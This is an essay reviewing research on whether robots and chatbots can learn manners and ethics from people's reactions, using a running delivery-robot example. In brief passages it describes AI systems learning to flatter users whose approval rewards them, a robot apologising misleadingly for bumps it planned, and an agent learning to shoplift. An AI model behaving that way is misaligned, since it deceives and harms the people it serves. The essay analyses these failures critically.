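People also react to a chatbot during a conversation, by thanking it, correcting it or asking again, and it could learn from these reactions without asking anyone for a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such reactions in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of conversations with language models. They tested whether a model improves when it learns from what the feedback was about, such as a wish for clarification, as well as from whether it was positive or negative. This helped on MTBench, a test of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Knowing that a user is dissatisfied, and even roughly why, may not be enough to work out a better answer to a hard question.

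Other researchers focus on frustration. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes learning from users' dissatisfaction, which it describes as plentiful. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses the sentiment in programmers' messages to a coding assistant to estimate their satisfaction. It suggests using that sentiment to find other signs of frustration, such as long conversations, that could cover users who don't express their feelings. But a programmer may also have a long conversation because the work is going well. If researchers check a sign only against sentiment, it will share the mistakes of the sentiment measure.

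*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which concerns a small language model that learns from users on the job, does more to account for politeness. Before scoring a reaction, its system checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanking the assistant for its effort doesn't count, and neither do sarcasm, hedging, silence or settling for what the assistant produced. The scores are 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for something that needs adjusting and 0 for wrong, with a separate option for unclear reactions. One behaviour the researchers gave their simulated user was a polite complaint, in which the user says thanks and then asks for the same thing again in different words.

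The delivery robot could use a similar option for Ana's tight smile, instead of recording the collision as a success. However, discarding unclear reactions gives blunt people more influence over what a machine learns, because polite people react less clearly. It also doesn't prevent a machine from learning to flatter, because a user who is delighted to hear that their business plan is brilliant reacts clearly even when the answer is bad.

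### Pleasure, reward and approval

If looking pleased is a poor target, a machine might aim for whatever people's brains treat as rewarding. Butlin examines this idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. He uses "reward function" to mean a person's innate tendency to treat some things as good or bad when learning what to value, not the hidden reward. Food and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury as negative. People have to learn to value books, sports or a particular friend.

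Butlin's test is whether a life with a lot of this reward would be good for the person living it. There is some reason to think it would be. Such a life would involve plenty of food and little physical suffering, and it would include real friendships if high levels of social reward depend on them. Some researchers think that progress in learning is also rewarding, in which case the person would gain knowledge and develop abilities too.

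But brains generate their own reward signals from what people perceive, so on one view, stimulating the brain directly could produce a high-reward life. If reward is simply pleasure, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score highly too, although many philosophers think such a life wouldn't be good. People may also have several learning systems with different reward functions, or none that fits the theory. Human reward is therefore a doubtful target, and a machine that optimized for it could give people something very like Yudkowsky's drug.

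Nandi (2018), in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, instead divides preferences into liking, wanting and approving. Liking is the pleasure someone experiences. Wanting is the motivation that gets them to act. Approving is their judgement of what they should do, including whether it fits their goals and self-image. An addict may want a drug without liking or approving of it. Someone may like and approve of a hobby but never feel motivated to start.

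Nandi suggests facial expressions as evidence of liking, behaviour as evidence of wanting and people's statements as evidence of approving. For example, Bob is on a diet and has a sweet tooth:

| What happens | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Bob doesn't see any sugar | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A robot that learned only from Bob's face, or only from what he does, would put sugar in front of him. One that learned only from what he says wouldn't let him eat any, but it would have no reason to prefer hiding the sugar to watching him resist it. If the robot combines the scores, the result depends on the rule it uses. One of Nandi's rules squares the amount by which each score falls short of 100 and adds up the results, which favours eating the sugar. Another gives priority to the lowest score when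 that score is bad enough, which favours keeping the sugar out of sight.

Approval is probably the closest of these to what someone wants on reflection, but the two can differ. Bob may approve of the diet only because he has a false belief about his health or would be embarrassed to say otherwise. Nandi recommends using several kinds of evidence, partly because a machine can treat conflicts between them as a sign that it may have misjudged someone. It could then ask Bob whether he wants help avoiding sugar before it hides the biscuits.

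## When one person's annoyance shows a rule of politeness

What the robot has learned about bumps so far concerns only Ana, just as Bob's diet concerns only Bob. A rule of politeness is shared by a group. The robot would need different evidence to learn each of three things: that Ana dislikes it when a robot bumps into her, that people in general dislike it, and that bumping into people is impolite.

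To learn what people in general dislike, and not just Ana, the robot needs reactions from more people, including some who rarely frown. But a larger sample won't show whether the things people dislike are impolite. Nearly everyone dislikes having blood taken, but they don't think the nurse is rude for taking it. Politeness can also call for something that nobody involved wants. In many offices, people hold the door for a colleague who is still some way off, and the colleague has to hurry, though both might prefer to let the door close.

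A behavior is a norm when people expect it of one another. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* contrasts the remark "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". If Ana makes the first remark, the robot learns what she dislikes. The second is a claim about how everyone should behave, and she could be mistaken. Her frown could mean either. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. On her account, whether people follow a social norm depends on what others who matter to them do or approve of, while people often regard moral norms as unconditional.

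A shared habit isn't enough either. Female fruit flies that watch other females choose mates come to prefer males of the same colour as those chosen, and this preference can spread and become a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether such a tradition would count as a norm, or whether somebody also has to enforce it. If everyone in Ana's corridor keeps to the left, the robot can find out whether this is a rule by watching how people react when someone keeps to the right.

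### Frowns from people the robot didn't touch

A sanction is a reaction that punishes someone for breaking a rule, from a frown to exclusion. Ana's frown may be a sanction, but she would probably also frown if she just disliked being bumped, so her frown is weak evidence of a rule. A frown from Ben, who was standing by the printer, is stronger evidence because he wasn't bumped.

An example with invented numbers shows how much more useful a frown is than a calm face. The robot starts with even odds that the building has a norm against bumping. If there is one, 15% of bystanders frown at the robot. If people only dislike being bumped themselves, 5% still frown, out of sympathy or because the noise startled them. One frown from Ben then raises the probability of a norm from 50% to 75%. One calm face lowers it only to 47%, and it takes ten to lower it to 25%. Even that calculation assumes bystanders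 react independently, which people standing together don't.

Ben may also frown because he isn't used to robots. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is probably very simple. People tend to like what is familiar and find the unexpected unpleasant, so they are friendlier to someone who behaves in the usual way. On this view Ben could scowl at a perfectly polite robot in its first week. The robot can partly check this by waiting, since scowls at mere novelty should fade as the staff get used to it. (Scowls at bumps may fade too, if people give up on it.)

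Apologies are good evidence of a rule of politeness, and the robot can observe them without bumping into anyone. If Ben knocks Ana's elbow and says sorry, he is treating the knock as something he has to make up for, even if she didn't mind. But people also say sorry out of sympathy, and sometimes the person who got bumped says it.

In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle describes how children first learn what normally happens and then watch how others respond when someone departs from it. The severity of the response indicates whether they are seeing a strict rule or a convenience. He points out that this fails for things people normally don't do, such as barging into colleagues, so people rely on being told about those.

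Stating the norm also helps punishment work. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and sanctions in a game where players decide whether to contribute to a common good. Punishment increased cooperation when it came with a signal about the norm. Similarly, telling the robot "We don't push past people here" would teach it that there is a rule, which a shove or a scowl leaves unclear.

### Infants who see someone else get into trouble

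Infants learn from anger at other people before they can understand much of what the angry person says. In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) showed 18-month-olds a woman doing something interesting with an object, such as pulling apart a toy dumbbell that popped. A second woman came in, watched her do it again and either complained angrily ("That's so annoying!") or made a neutral comment. The researchers chose words that infants of this age wouldn't usually understand, so the infants had to rely on the second woman's face and voice. The second woman then went quiet, and the infant had 20 seconds with the object. Each infant saw three objects, so the maximum copying score was 3.

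| What the second woman did | Average actions copied, 96 infants | Average actions copied, 72 other infants |
|---|---|---|
| Got angry, then stayed with her face visible | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Made a neutral comment, then stayed with her face visible | 2.28 | 2.33 |
| Got angry, then left (first group) or turned her back (second group) | 2.78 | 2.71 |

In the first experiment, infants also took about five seconds to touch the object when the angry woman stayed, compared with less than one second otherwise. They didn't look upset during her outburst, which counts against the idea that her anger simply frightened them. They seem to have worked out that she might object if they did the same thing.

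The infants held back even though nobody had been angry with them, which the delivery robot has not managed. A robot with the same ability could see Ben tell off a courier for barging and then take more care itself. But the infants held back only while the woman could see them, much like the robot that bumps into Ana when her back is turned, so this is weak evidence that they had learned a rule. They may have learned only what annoys this woman, or when it is safe to annoy her.

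In *Will You Be Angry Too?* (2016), Ruba tested whether infants extend what they learn to other people. The 128 infants, aged 15 months, watched the same kind of scene with three objects. With a fourth object, a new woman who had shown no emotion watched some of the infants. Those who had seen anger earlier were as hesitant in front of her as other infants were in front of the angry woman.

The fourth object and the action were both new, so the infants can't have learned a rule against that action in particular. They had certainly generalised, but perhaps too far, as they may have concluded that adults in this room get cross. A robot that did the same would become too cautious throughout the building after Ana was annoyed with it one morning.

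Even nine-month-olds distinguish some of what people share from what is personal. In an earlier experiment Ruba describes, they expected a second person to use the same name for an object as the first person did, but not to have the same favourite. The manner of the person showing an emotion may also matter. In another experiment she describes, a woman showed pleasure at one object and disgust at another. Infants were more likely to hand the liked object to a newcomer if the woman had greeted them and looked at them while she reacted. One reading is that eye contact led infants to treat her reaction as information about the object instead of her own taste. Ruba's simpler reading is that infants expected the two women to be alike because both were friendly.

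### Simulated agents that punish one another

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built software agents that learn what their group punishes and then help to punish it. In one of their two games, agents eat berries of three colours and can replant the bushes. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group eats better if it plants a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and each does better by eating while others plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey as it eats, which makes freeloaders easy to spot.

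Agents can zap one another. A zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and costs it 10 points. Every agent gets a record of all the zaps, and of all the times an agent could have zapped another and didn't. From this it trains a classifier $\Psi$, which estimates how likely the group is to disapprove of what the agent sees in front of it. It then gets an extra reward for zapping in line with the group:

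$$\Omega = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi \ge 0.5 \\ -\beta & \text{if it zaps and } \Psi < 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if it doesn't zap} \end{cases}$$

In the main experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so the penalty for zapping against the group's view was larger than the reward for agreeing with it. A behaviour in the game is wrong only if the group has punished similar behaviour before.

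Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour and earned more than groups without it. They didn't zap more often, so the improvement must have come from when and whom they zapped. But small accidents early in a run decided which colour the group settled on, and some groups ended up planting mostly blue, which was nobody's favourite. A newcomer who watched such a group punish an agent for planting red could correctly infer that there was a norm, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone liked blue.

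People may punish behaviour that isn't harmful. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had agents forage where some berries were poisonous but took time to cause harm. A taboo on these berries helped because punishment came sooner than the illness. When a harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and they did better in the middle of training. Presumably the second taboo gave them more practice. If human groups work at all like this, a robot that sees people punish something should be slow to infer that it hurts anybody.

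Some features of the berry game would be hard to reproduce in an office. All the agents know which events are sanctions, but the robot has to guess whether a frown is one. Vinitsky and colleagues also count every missed chance to zap as approval. That assumption works when agents have a reason to zap, but not with polite people in an office.

In the second game, where agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell when the classifier kept learning throughout training, so the researchers normally froze it partway. They aren't sure why earnings fell, but the agents may have stopped doing what the group punished, so the classifier saw no more examples of that behavior and stopped classifying it as forbidden. A delivery robot that takes the detour and learns only from recent weeks may likewise gradually return to the short route.

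Agents that learned only from sanctions they had witnessed themselves did better than agents with no classifier, but worse than agents with the public record. A fleet of robots could similarly share records of the frowns each robot sees, though this would somewhat reduce the privacy of the people recorded.

### A need for company

In all these systems, a designer decides which signals count as disapproval. In *From social interaction to ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil set out a research plan for socially acceptable machines, starting from motivation. They think such machines need social rewards, as well as learning systems that overcome the limits of plain reinforcement learning. They suggest thinking in terms of "needs", which would connect simple rewards to goals in both communication and action.

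The need that matters for politeness is social interaction. The delivery robot could, for example, lose a point for every hour that nobody greets it, talks to it or hands it a parcel. If it keeps bumping into people, they start avoiding it by taking the stairs and carrying their own post, and its score falls. The robot doesn't have to recognise a frown, and its designers don't have to list the ways of being rude, because people withdraw from rude company whatever form the rudeness takes. Malle gives a similar account of children, who accept rules partly because they want approval and are sensitive to exclusion.

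The main problem is that withdrawal is a slow and vague signal. If Ana begins avoiding the robot on Thursday, the cause could be Monday's bump, Wednesday's motor noise or a deadline. A need for company also gives the robot a reason to linger, as a reward for smiles does.

Learning politeness from people's expressions works worst where people punish a breach without showing annoyance. They may keep greeting the robot pleasantly while asking the manager to get rid of it. Rules about how to enforce other rules are called metanorms, and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that they vary substantially between societies. Suppose 30% of bystanders in one office show that they disapprove of a bump and 3% do in another, though people in both offices expect equally good manners. A robot that counted reactions would conclude that people in the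 second office care a tenth as much. Before it can interpret silence, it has to learn how people there normally object, perhaps by watching what they do when a colleague breaks a rule they clearly have.

### Crowded trains and emergencies

A norm against bumping has exceptions. Passengers on a packed train press against one another without apologising, and a rescuer may shove someone out of the way of a falling shelf. A robot that averaged people's reactions across ordinary situations and these exceptions would learn a weak rule that was wrong in almost every situation.

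Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, keep the norms separate and learn when each one applies. Their example is a household robot for which privacy matters at the bathroom door but not at the kitchen door. Each norm $k$ has its own reward function $R_k$, the task has $R_0$, and the robot can act on the weighted sum

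$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \phi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

where $c$ is the context and the weights $\phi_k$ add up to 1. Take the earlier routes of 10 and 14 steps, with a norm that charges 10 for a bump. If task and norm each get a weight of 0.5, going through Ana scores −10 and going round her −7. If the robot is carrying a defibrillator and the task gets 0.9, going through still scores −10 but the detour drops to −12.6.

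Keeping context separate from the robot's state also saves a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings make 1,024 possible contexts. Including them in the state would make each round of the learning calculation require roughly a million times as much computation as ignoring context. With six norms and separate contexts, it requires about six times as much. The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't change the context, which is doubtful if the robot can cause a crowd by blocking the corridor.

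Guo and colleagues learn the norms from demonstrations by someone who already follows them. Learning them from frowns would be harder, because the robot would see only a few frowns, spread across many contexts. It may never see enough emergencies to learn from people's reactions that an emergency overrides the rule.

### Customs, prejudices and disagreements

Acceptable distances differ between cultures, and Hall's 1.2 metres described only the Americans he observed. If colleagues in one office pass each other at 40 centimetres and those in another leave 80, a robot that pooled the reactions from both would settle on about 60, which is too close for the second office and needlessly wide for the first. It should keep a separate estimate for each building and use the evidence from one as a starting guess in the next. Leaving extra space is fairly safe in a corridor, but in a conversation, a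 robot that keeps edging away may seem rude to people who stand close.

Prejudice is a harder case, because the robot can make every inference correctly and still learn a prejudiced rule. Suppose staff frown whenever it holds the lift for a cleaner from a minority they look down on. Bystanders frown as well as those who have to wait, they frown consistently, and nobody frowns when it holds the lift for a manager. This pattern passes all the tests above for a norm, and more frowns would only make the robot more confident that it is one. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms can discriminate unfairly.

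The robot could at least notice when reactions depend on who is in the lift rather than on what the robot did, and refer those cases to a person. It should also allow for bias in whose reactions it sees. The cleaner may risk more by scowling at the staff than they risk by scowling at her, so the reactions over-represent people who can safely show disapproval. Whether the robot should follow a norm it has correctly identified is an ethical question that counting people's reactions can't answer.

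Often there is no norm. If 60% of the staff like the robot to chirp before a corner and 40% hate it, the robot has learned two preferences and would be wrong to say that chirping is polite. It could chirp only for the people who like it, if it can tell who is coming. To find out whether a rule exists, the robot's owners could ask each person what they prefer and what they think their colleagues expect. As with the blue berries, the answers may show that everyone follows a rule that nobody wants.

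### Rules learned from text

In 2015, Malle thought that the only practical way to show a robot enough breaches of norms and people's responses to them was to use film and television. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of writing, in which people complain about being jostled, apologise for jostling others and teach their children not to do it. A robot that can consult such a model doesn't have to bump into Ana to learn that bumping into people is rude.

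In the earlier example, the robot began with a probability of 0.40 that Ana minds contact, which left the two routes tied. If a language model lets it begin at 0.95, the expected penalty for a bump is 9.5. The route that bumps into her then scores −19.5 and the detour scores −14, so the robot goes around her on its first day.

The higher starting point also protects people who are too polite to frown. This example uses the earlier figures, in which 25% of annoyed people and 5% of others scowl, and assumes that every bump annoys Ana if she minds contact. After one bump, a robot that starts at 0.40 would take her calm face as reason enough to bump into her again, while a robot that starts at 0.95 would need to see a calm face after each of 15 bumps.

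Text also has weaknesses as a source of norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that when robots learn what is normal from examples such as children's stories, the stories may preserve norms that people have since dropped. Manners towards robots raise the opposite problem, since people have had little time to form them, let alone write them down. A model may be accurate about how close a stranger should stand but unreliable about how close a machine with a whining motor should.

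Knowing a rule in words is also different from recognising when it applies. EgoNormia, a 2025 benchmark, tests this in vision-language models by showing them first-person videos and having them pick the appropriate next action and the reason for it. The situations include ones that involve politeness and personal distance. When the benchmark came out, the best models did much worse than people. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but a good score would still show only that a model agrees with what people in general consider appropriate.

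Ana's reactions are most useful for learning what she in particular wants at a given moment, which no book or benchmark could contain. Ben may not care if the robot brushes his sleeve, while Ana can't bear to have it behind her. On most days she likes it to wait until she has passed, but today she is carrying a tray and wants it out of the way at once. The robot can use a language model to generate both possibilities, and her face as it slows down may show which one is right.

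## Whether this is a first step toward ethical agents

A robot could learn what Ana wants and which manners her building expects, and still treat people badly. It might correctly learn that staff frown when it holds the lift for the cleaner, and so stop holding it. An ethical agent would have to consider how its actions affect people and avoid wronging them, including people who can't punish it.

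The case for starting with frowns anyway has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An ethical agent gives weight to how its actions affect others.
2. Nobody can write that weight down completely in advance.
3. People's reactions carry information about those effects.
4. A machine can extract some of that information.
5. Learning from reactions is therefore a step toward specifying an ethical agent's reward.

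The premises are fairly well supported. Consequentialists judge actions entirely by their effects, and theories based on duties or rights still forbid injuring people. The robot waiter that knocked over the wine cabinet shows how much a designer can leave out. In the taxi and pizza experiments, machines got information from people's actions and expressions, though the information was often weak.

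Whether learning from expressions is a first step toward ethical agents depends on what "first step" means. It is not a necessary step. Bertram Malle, writing for Robohub, counts a hot iron that switches itself off as the simplest form of machine morality, and such an iron doesn't learn from facial expressions. Learning from expressions may come first in time for children, who respond to distress before they can follow an argument, but a robot can now start from what a language model has learned from text. People's reactions are still useful to learn from, but only as far as they track what matters ethically.

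### Annoyance and wrongness

A robot that learned right and wrong from people's faces would confuse what pleases people with what is right. It would stop ticketing cars parked outside fire exits because tickets annoy drivers, even though a parking inspector who writes them does nothing wrong. It would also start praising bad business plans because praise delights their authors, even though the flattery may ruin them.

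*Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a home robot that treats a user's emotion as a fact about the situation rather than as a judgment of the robot's actions. When deciding which requested objects to fetch, the robot considers how pleasant and how intense the user's emotion is. If someone who is extremely angry asks for something dangerous, such as a knife, it usually refuses. A robot rewarded for reducing anger would hand over the knife, because refusing would presumably make the person angrier.

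A defender of the argument could reply that these examples include too few people's expressions and stop too early. The ticket annoys one driver, but the people inside the building would be far more upset if they couldn't get out in a fire. The person who wrote the business plan will look miserable when he goes bankrupt. This is a good reply, but the people inside don't know that a car was blocking the exit, so their faces show no reaction to it. To take them into account, the robot must already know that they matter and what a fire would do to them.

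In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson offers a way to narrow the gap. Someone who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you just as much as someone who does it out of contempt, he points out, but you will usually resent only the second person. On Strawson's account, resentment is a response to someone's ill will or indifference towards you, and indignation is the corresponding response on another person's behalf. Both are much closer to a judgement of wrongdoing than annoyance is. If the robot could tell them from annoyance, Ben's indignation would teach it more about ethics than Ana's irritation over her coffee.

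However, Strawson also describes an "objective" attitude, which we take towards people we see as something to manage, treat or train. Many people probably take it towards a delivery robot. Ana may be annoyed with the robot as she would be with a swinging door, and resent the company that bought it instead. The robot's camera would then rarely record resentment, the most informative reaction. Resentment can also be misplaced, as the driver's probably is.

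Whether Ana's resentment would be fair depends partly on why the robot hit her. Blair, Marsh and colleagues suggest in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* that people call harm "bad" when nobody intended it and "wrong" when somebody did. They count harm as intended if someone expected it, which is why a drunk driver who kills people has done wrong. They also discuss Joshua Knobe's experiment about a company chairman who cares only about profit and approves a programme that he knows will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 85% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the programme helped.

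Ana may frown the same way whether the robot hits her because a wheel jams or because it predicts the bump, estimates the penalty at 3.6 and drives into her anyway to save four steps. The jammed wheel is a bad outcome, but the predicted bump is more like the chairman's case, with the designers in the chairman's role.

An apology can also mislead the person about whether the robot meant to bump into her. Blair and colleagues describe embarrassment as a signal that someone accepts the shared standard and wants to repair the relationship. Observers respond better to people who show embarrassment, and people show it mainly when they didn't mean to break the rule. If the robot chirped an apology after every bump, it would wrongly suggest that the bumps it had planned were accidents.

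### Manners and morals

Psychologists distinguish conventional rules, which keep behaviour uniform within a group, from moral rules, which concern people's rights and welfare. Talking in class breaks a conventional rule, and hitting a classmate breaks a moral one. Children make this distinction from the age of 39 months. They think that talking is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is still wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* calls moral rules "authority-independent". People also explain why talking is wrong by referring to the rule, and why hitting is wrong by referring to the victim. They judge some breaches of convention to be worse than some moral ones, so the distinction isn't just one of seriousness.

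Blair and colleagues describe an experiment by Judith Smetana that put participants in nearly the robot's position, because they knew nothing about an act except its made-up name and how somebody had reacted to it. When they heard that "X has done dool and made Y cry", they treated dool as a moral offence. When they heard that the teacher had told X off, they treated it as a breach of convention.

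Bumping into someone can be a breach of convention or a moral wrong. Blair and colleagues give two examples of conventional breaches on a bus: taking another person's seat and accidentally falling into someone's space. A light brush against Ana's sleeve seems similar. If the building gave robots the right of way and everyone knew it, the brush might stop being rude. But knocking over an elderly visitor would be wrong whatever the building's rules were. The robot therefore needs separate penalties for rudeness and injury, and the people in charge should be able to lower only the one for rudeness.

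According to Blair and colleagues, we learn conventions from other people's anger and moral rules from victims' fear and sadness. Ana's scowl would then mark the bump as bad manners, while a cry of pain would mark it as harm. But people whom a robot has hurt are often angry too, and the models that Cowen and colleagues trained on thousands of faces couldn't cleanly separate anger from sadness.

Learning from anger has another drawback. Blair and colleagues think people take particular care to avoid angering those above them in rank. A robot that did the same would try harder to avoid bumping into managers than into cleaners.

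### Distress as the root of moral learning

*The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) contains the psychological theory most similar to this argument. Blair suggests that people are predisposed to find others' distress unpleasant. When a child hits someone who then cries, the child learns to associate hitting with that unpleasantness, and eventually even the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant. Blair attributes this learning to the amygdala, which passes information about expected outcomes to an area at the front of the brain that guides decisions. In reinforcement learning terms, the victim's distress is a negative reward. The association remains when a teacher suspends the rule against hitting, which would explain why children still say that hitting is wrong.

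Much of Blair's evidence comes from people with psychopathy, a disorder that involves reduced guilt and empathy. They have weaker bodily responses to others' distress and are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. In his studies, they also distinguished less between moral and conventional breaches, although he found no evidence of a general problem with abstract reasoning. Children with autism, who have difficulty working out what others are thinking, do make the distinction. Blair therefore concludes that the distinction depends on an emotional response to distress rather than on abstract reasoning. This would suit robots like the simulated taxi, which learned from faces without working out what anyone thought.

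The evidence from psychopathy has since weakened. *Psychopaths and blame* calls the account "highly controversial" and points out that Blair's sample was small. His participants also tended to make the surprising mistake of saying that no breach was acceptable, whoever allowed it. Prisoners might answer that way to make a good impression. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012) tested 109 prisoners with a forced-choice format designed to limit such answers, and found no relationship between their total psychopathy scores and how well they did.

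*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, so it accounted for about 3% and 1% of the variation. These studies used other tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about the distinction between morals and manners.

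Some researchers conclude that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care. If so, Blair's theory may be better at explaining why people care about harm than how they recognise it. That would still help the argument, which is about what goes into the robot's reward. Knowledge that isn't reflected in the reward doesn't change what the robot does. For example, a robot with a language model could explain why barging into people is wrong and still do it because its designers rewarded it only for speed.

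The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a different objection, which applies to robots regardless of what is true about psychopathy. Earthquakes cause great distress, but nobody thinks an earthquake acts wrongly. Blair and colleagues answer by adding an understanding of intentions to their theory, alongside the response to distress. So even on their theory, a learner that responds only to distress can learn that something is bad, but not that somebody has done wrong.

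### Learning that harm is bad by doing it

According to *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, learning to avoid moral transgressions involves committing one and then being "punished" by the victim's distress. This may be tolerable in toddlers, who can do little harm. Rolf, Crook and Steil object that a machine must not harm someone to learn that harm is bad, as it would with plain reinforcement learning.

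Rare injuries make the problem worse. If one bump in 1,000 breaks a bone, the robot would need to bump into people about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of causing at least one fracture to learn from. It couldn't infer from the frowns after the other bumps that a fracture was possible.

The robot needs physics and medicine to predict how badly a collision at a given speed would injure someone. A defender might argue that it can extrapolate from mild reactions. If Ana flinches when it comes at her at 1 metre per second, it should expect something worse at 3, when it has nine times the kinetic energy. But her flinch mostly reflects fright, which is a poor guide to how badly she would be hurt.

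Rolf, Crook and Steil's remedy is language, which can describe acts the robot hasn't yet done. Someone can tell the robot that an old man who falls may break his hip, so it can learn this without knocking anyone over. Parents use language for a similar purpose. Blair reports that when a child has hurt someone, caregivers tend to talk about what happened to the victim, whereas when a child has broken a convention, they tend to talk about the rule or the punishment.

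Records of past accidents can serve the same purpose. For *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used hospital injury reports to create dangerous situations for testing the models that control robots, so nobody else had to be hurt. Reactions are then mainly useful for learning about small harms, where a mistake does little damage. The robot should know about serious harms before it enters the corridor.

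### Victims who don't react

Some people harmed by a robot or chatbot never show displeasure that it could learn from. The owner of a crushed parcel may be on holiday, users deceived by a chatbot about a booking may thank it, and a stoic colleague may rub his shin and say nothing. If the company dumps the robot's old batteries where they leak into the groundwater, the people harmed may include some who haven't been born yet.

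Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, give an example in which the victim reacts only sometimes. An agent in a shop can buy a trinket for $30 that is worth $60 to it, or walk out without paying and risk a penalty of 100 if it is caught. Buying earns 30. If the probability of getting caught is $p$, stealing earns

$$60 - 100p$$

so stealing pays whenever $p$ is below 0.3. (This ignores a small penalty for time spent in the shop.) Another machine that inferred its reward by watching this agent would learn to shoplift too.

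The best reply is that the robot should use reactions as evidence and predict how someone would react if they knew. This worked for Ana when her back was turned, and it works for the absent owner because the robot has seen other people open crushed parcels. For the deceived user, the robot has to imagine how someone who knows the truth would react. For the stoic, it can ask in private or watch whether he starts taking the stairs.

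People's reactions can help the robot estimate how an action affects them, but don't settle how much weight each person should get. Even the wishes of people not yet born are fairly predictable, since they won't want poison in their water. But the robot can't learn from anyone's face how much those people should count compared with a cheaper way to get rid of batteries today. The same question arises for the owner of the parcel, but it is easy to overlook there because nearly everyone agrees on the answer.

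### Paying for an injury with deliveries

Rolf, Crook and Steil also object that when an agent adds up its rewards, later good conduct can make up for an injury. Suppose a shortcut through a busy stairwell lets the robot make one extra delivery each working day, worth 10, but injures someone every three years. If the penalty for an injury is 5,000, the robot takes the shortcut, because the 750 extra deliveries are worth 7,500. The designers could double the penalty, but enough deliveries can outweigh any finite penalty. The robot would still take a shortcut that injured someone every five years, since it would gain 12,500 and lose 10,000.

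They propose needs that the agent can't trade against one another. People have needs somewhat like this, since no amount of bread makes up for having nothing to drink. For the robot, designers could keep injury out of the total and set a limit instead:

$$\text{maximise expected reward from deliveries, subject to } P(\text{injury}) \le \varepsilon$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ can't be zero, because any movement carries some risk and the robot could then never move. Critics may say that this is still a trade-off, and to some extent it is, but once the designers have set the limit, the robot has no reason to exceed it when there are more parcels to deliver.

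Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, found that researchers often use multi-objective methods, which give an agent ethical objectives alongside its main task. This helps only if the objectives stay separate, because if the program eventually adds them up with fixed weights, enough deliveries can again outweigh an injury.

A consequentialist could also object that some trades are right, as when a robot carrying a defibrillator risks bruising someone. Most people accept some trades of this kind but not others. Marshall and colleagues describe two well-known dilemmas in which killing one person saves five. Most people find it more acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it kills one person than to push a man off a bridge to stop it. An agent that only added up lives would treat the two cases alike, and so would an agent that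 forbade every trade. Designers who want some needs to be protected from trades therefore still have to decide when to allow exceptions.

### Preferences, interests and values

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes several aims an AI system could have. It could follow people's instructions or their intentions. It could act on the preferences their behaviour reveals, or on those they would have if they were informed. It could also serve their interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, or act on values, meaning what it morally ought to do.

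During a fire alarm, preferences, interests and values can conflict, even in Ana's corridor. Ana prefers to take the lift down with her laptop, but it is in her interest for the robot to block the lift, even if she scowls. If a colleague in a wheelchair is waiting for help, whom the robot should attend to first is also a question of values, and neither woman's preferences alone can answer it.

Gabriel thinks preferences are a poor final target. People want things that harm them or others, and may lower their expectations to suit bad circumstances, as a cleaner might after years of people barging past her. He favours values, but people disagree about them, so he looks for principles they could accept as fair. He considers principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. He also considers principles people would choose without knowing their own position in society,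 and ones they would reach by voting.

A defender of preferences could reply that designers who claim to know Ana's interests better than she does may be wrong, and her frown is one of the few ways they would find out. Reactions could then be good evidence of her preferences, weaker evidence of her interests, and a useful check on people who claim to speak for either. But they are poor evidence of what is fair. Malle says that a robot, like a newborn, should learn the norms of its community. However, *Moral Development*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that children also come to disagree with authorities and prevailing norms. A robot that learned only what the staff approved of would never object to how they treat the cleaner.

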